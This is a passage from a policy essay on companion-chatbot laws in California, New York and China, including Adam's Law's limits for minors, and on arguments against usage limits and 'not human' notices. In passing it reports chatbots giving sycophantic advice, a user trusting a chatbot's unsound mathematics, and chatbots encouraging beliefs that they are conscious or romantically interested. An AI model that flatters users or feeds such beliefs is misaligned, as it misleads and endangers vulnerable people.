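| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| New York's companion law | All users | Say that they are not communicating with a human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
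| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All users | Say that they are interacting with AI, not a person | At first use, at each new login, and when a user shows signs of excessive dependence |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All users | Remind them to pause | After two hours of continuous use |

California's rules apply to "companion chatbots", which *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. The rules could well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since many people also use it for companionship.

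California's law guarantees most adults very little. A company must tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. Legislators dropped two broader requirements from an earlier draft. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, companies would have had to remind every user that the chatbot is artificial, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, and to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more.

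New York's law, in force since November 2025, does protect adults. Someone who talked to a companion chatbot for ten hours without stopping would receive the notice at the start and again after three, six and nine hours. But the notice only has to state that the chatbot isn't human, so the company doesn't have to suggest a break.

China's draft rules addressed dependence more directly by barring companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage addiction, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion service. The final rules may differ.

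California will soon replace its rules for minors. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day for users under 18. It also turns off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, claiming to understand the child in a special way, or discouraging breaks. They must also remind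 children periodically that they are talking to AI, but the law doesn't specify how often.

These duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, and it deletes the older duties to known minors. California therefore appears to have left a six-month gap in which it won't require the three-hour break reminder for anyone. Companies can keep showing the reminder, and they would have little reason to remove it for half a year.

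Adam's Law is stronger than a reminder because it combines time limits with changes to memory and to the chatbot's behaviour. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but a teenager can switch to another company's. A 16-year-old may also be able to reopen a stored conversation the next day with its full context.

None of the reminders would have corrected Brooks's main mistake, which was believing that the chatbot's mathematics was sound. He already knew he was talking to software. Advice can mislead people even when they are told it comes from AI. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same advice, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, but sycophantic advice made them just as sure they were in the right under either label.

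### The case against limits

Some people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, and limiting its use could take away their only company before they find any other. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. They conclude that a companion intensifies the user's existing emotional state, which helps some people and harms others. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because it fits both good and bad outcomes. The researchers also recruited from an online community devoted to these relationships, so they were less likely to reach people who had ended one. The interviews still show that some users value these companions while knowing that they are virtual.

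The trials offer modest support for the idea that chatbots can comfort people. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than colder versions did, though this benefit shrank over the month. Comfort can be worth having even if it doesn't improve long-term wellbeing, just as people watch television for hours without expecting it to cure their loneliness.

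Adults also have a right to spend their time in ways that others consider foolish. Huang and colleagues allow for this by treating their rules as defaults, which an informed adult can override by asking for role-play. That seems reasonable for romance and fiction, but less convincing for someone who has stopped sleeping and believes the chatbot is a captive mind, because that person's choice may rest on the delusion. However, a company would need strong evidence that a user is deluded before acting, and detectors are usually wrong about who is.

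Usage limits meant for children can affect adults too. Under Adam's Law, a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. It can't change the default limits for a user unless it actually knows that the user is not a child. An adult could then face a two-hour daily limit until they proved their age, and some would refuse to do that for a product that holds their most private conversations.

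Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also do harm. A user who confides in one after a bereavement may already know what it is, and a notice mid-conversation may only emphasise that no person is there. For someone who believes the chatbot is conscious, the notice might even support the delusion. James, who wanted to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, could have read a compulsory denial as proof that the company was silencing it. These harms are hypothetical, and researchers should test for them before more states require frequent notices. Notices may work better if they suggest something the user can do, as in "I'm an AI, and I'd like you to have a person with you tonight", instead of only stating "You are not communicating with a human".

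A hard time limit is dangerous in a crisis. If time runs out just after a user has mentioned suicide, the product should connect them to a crisis line or another person before closing the chat.

Removing or changing a companion can also cause real grief. When Replika, a companion app, suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users compared the feeling to losing a partner, and moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines to the page. Replika later restored the feature for existing users. Pang and colleagues recommend that companies protect the continuity of these relationships. That can't mean keeping a dangerous model forever, but a company could announce a change in advance, explain what will be different and offer human support.

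The company's explanation of the change matters especially for users who are already deluded. Alex Taylor reportedly believed that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. If a companion's personality disappears overnight without an explanation, a user with similar beliefs could easily take it as evidence of another killing.
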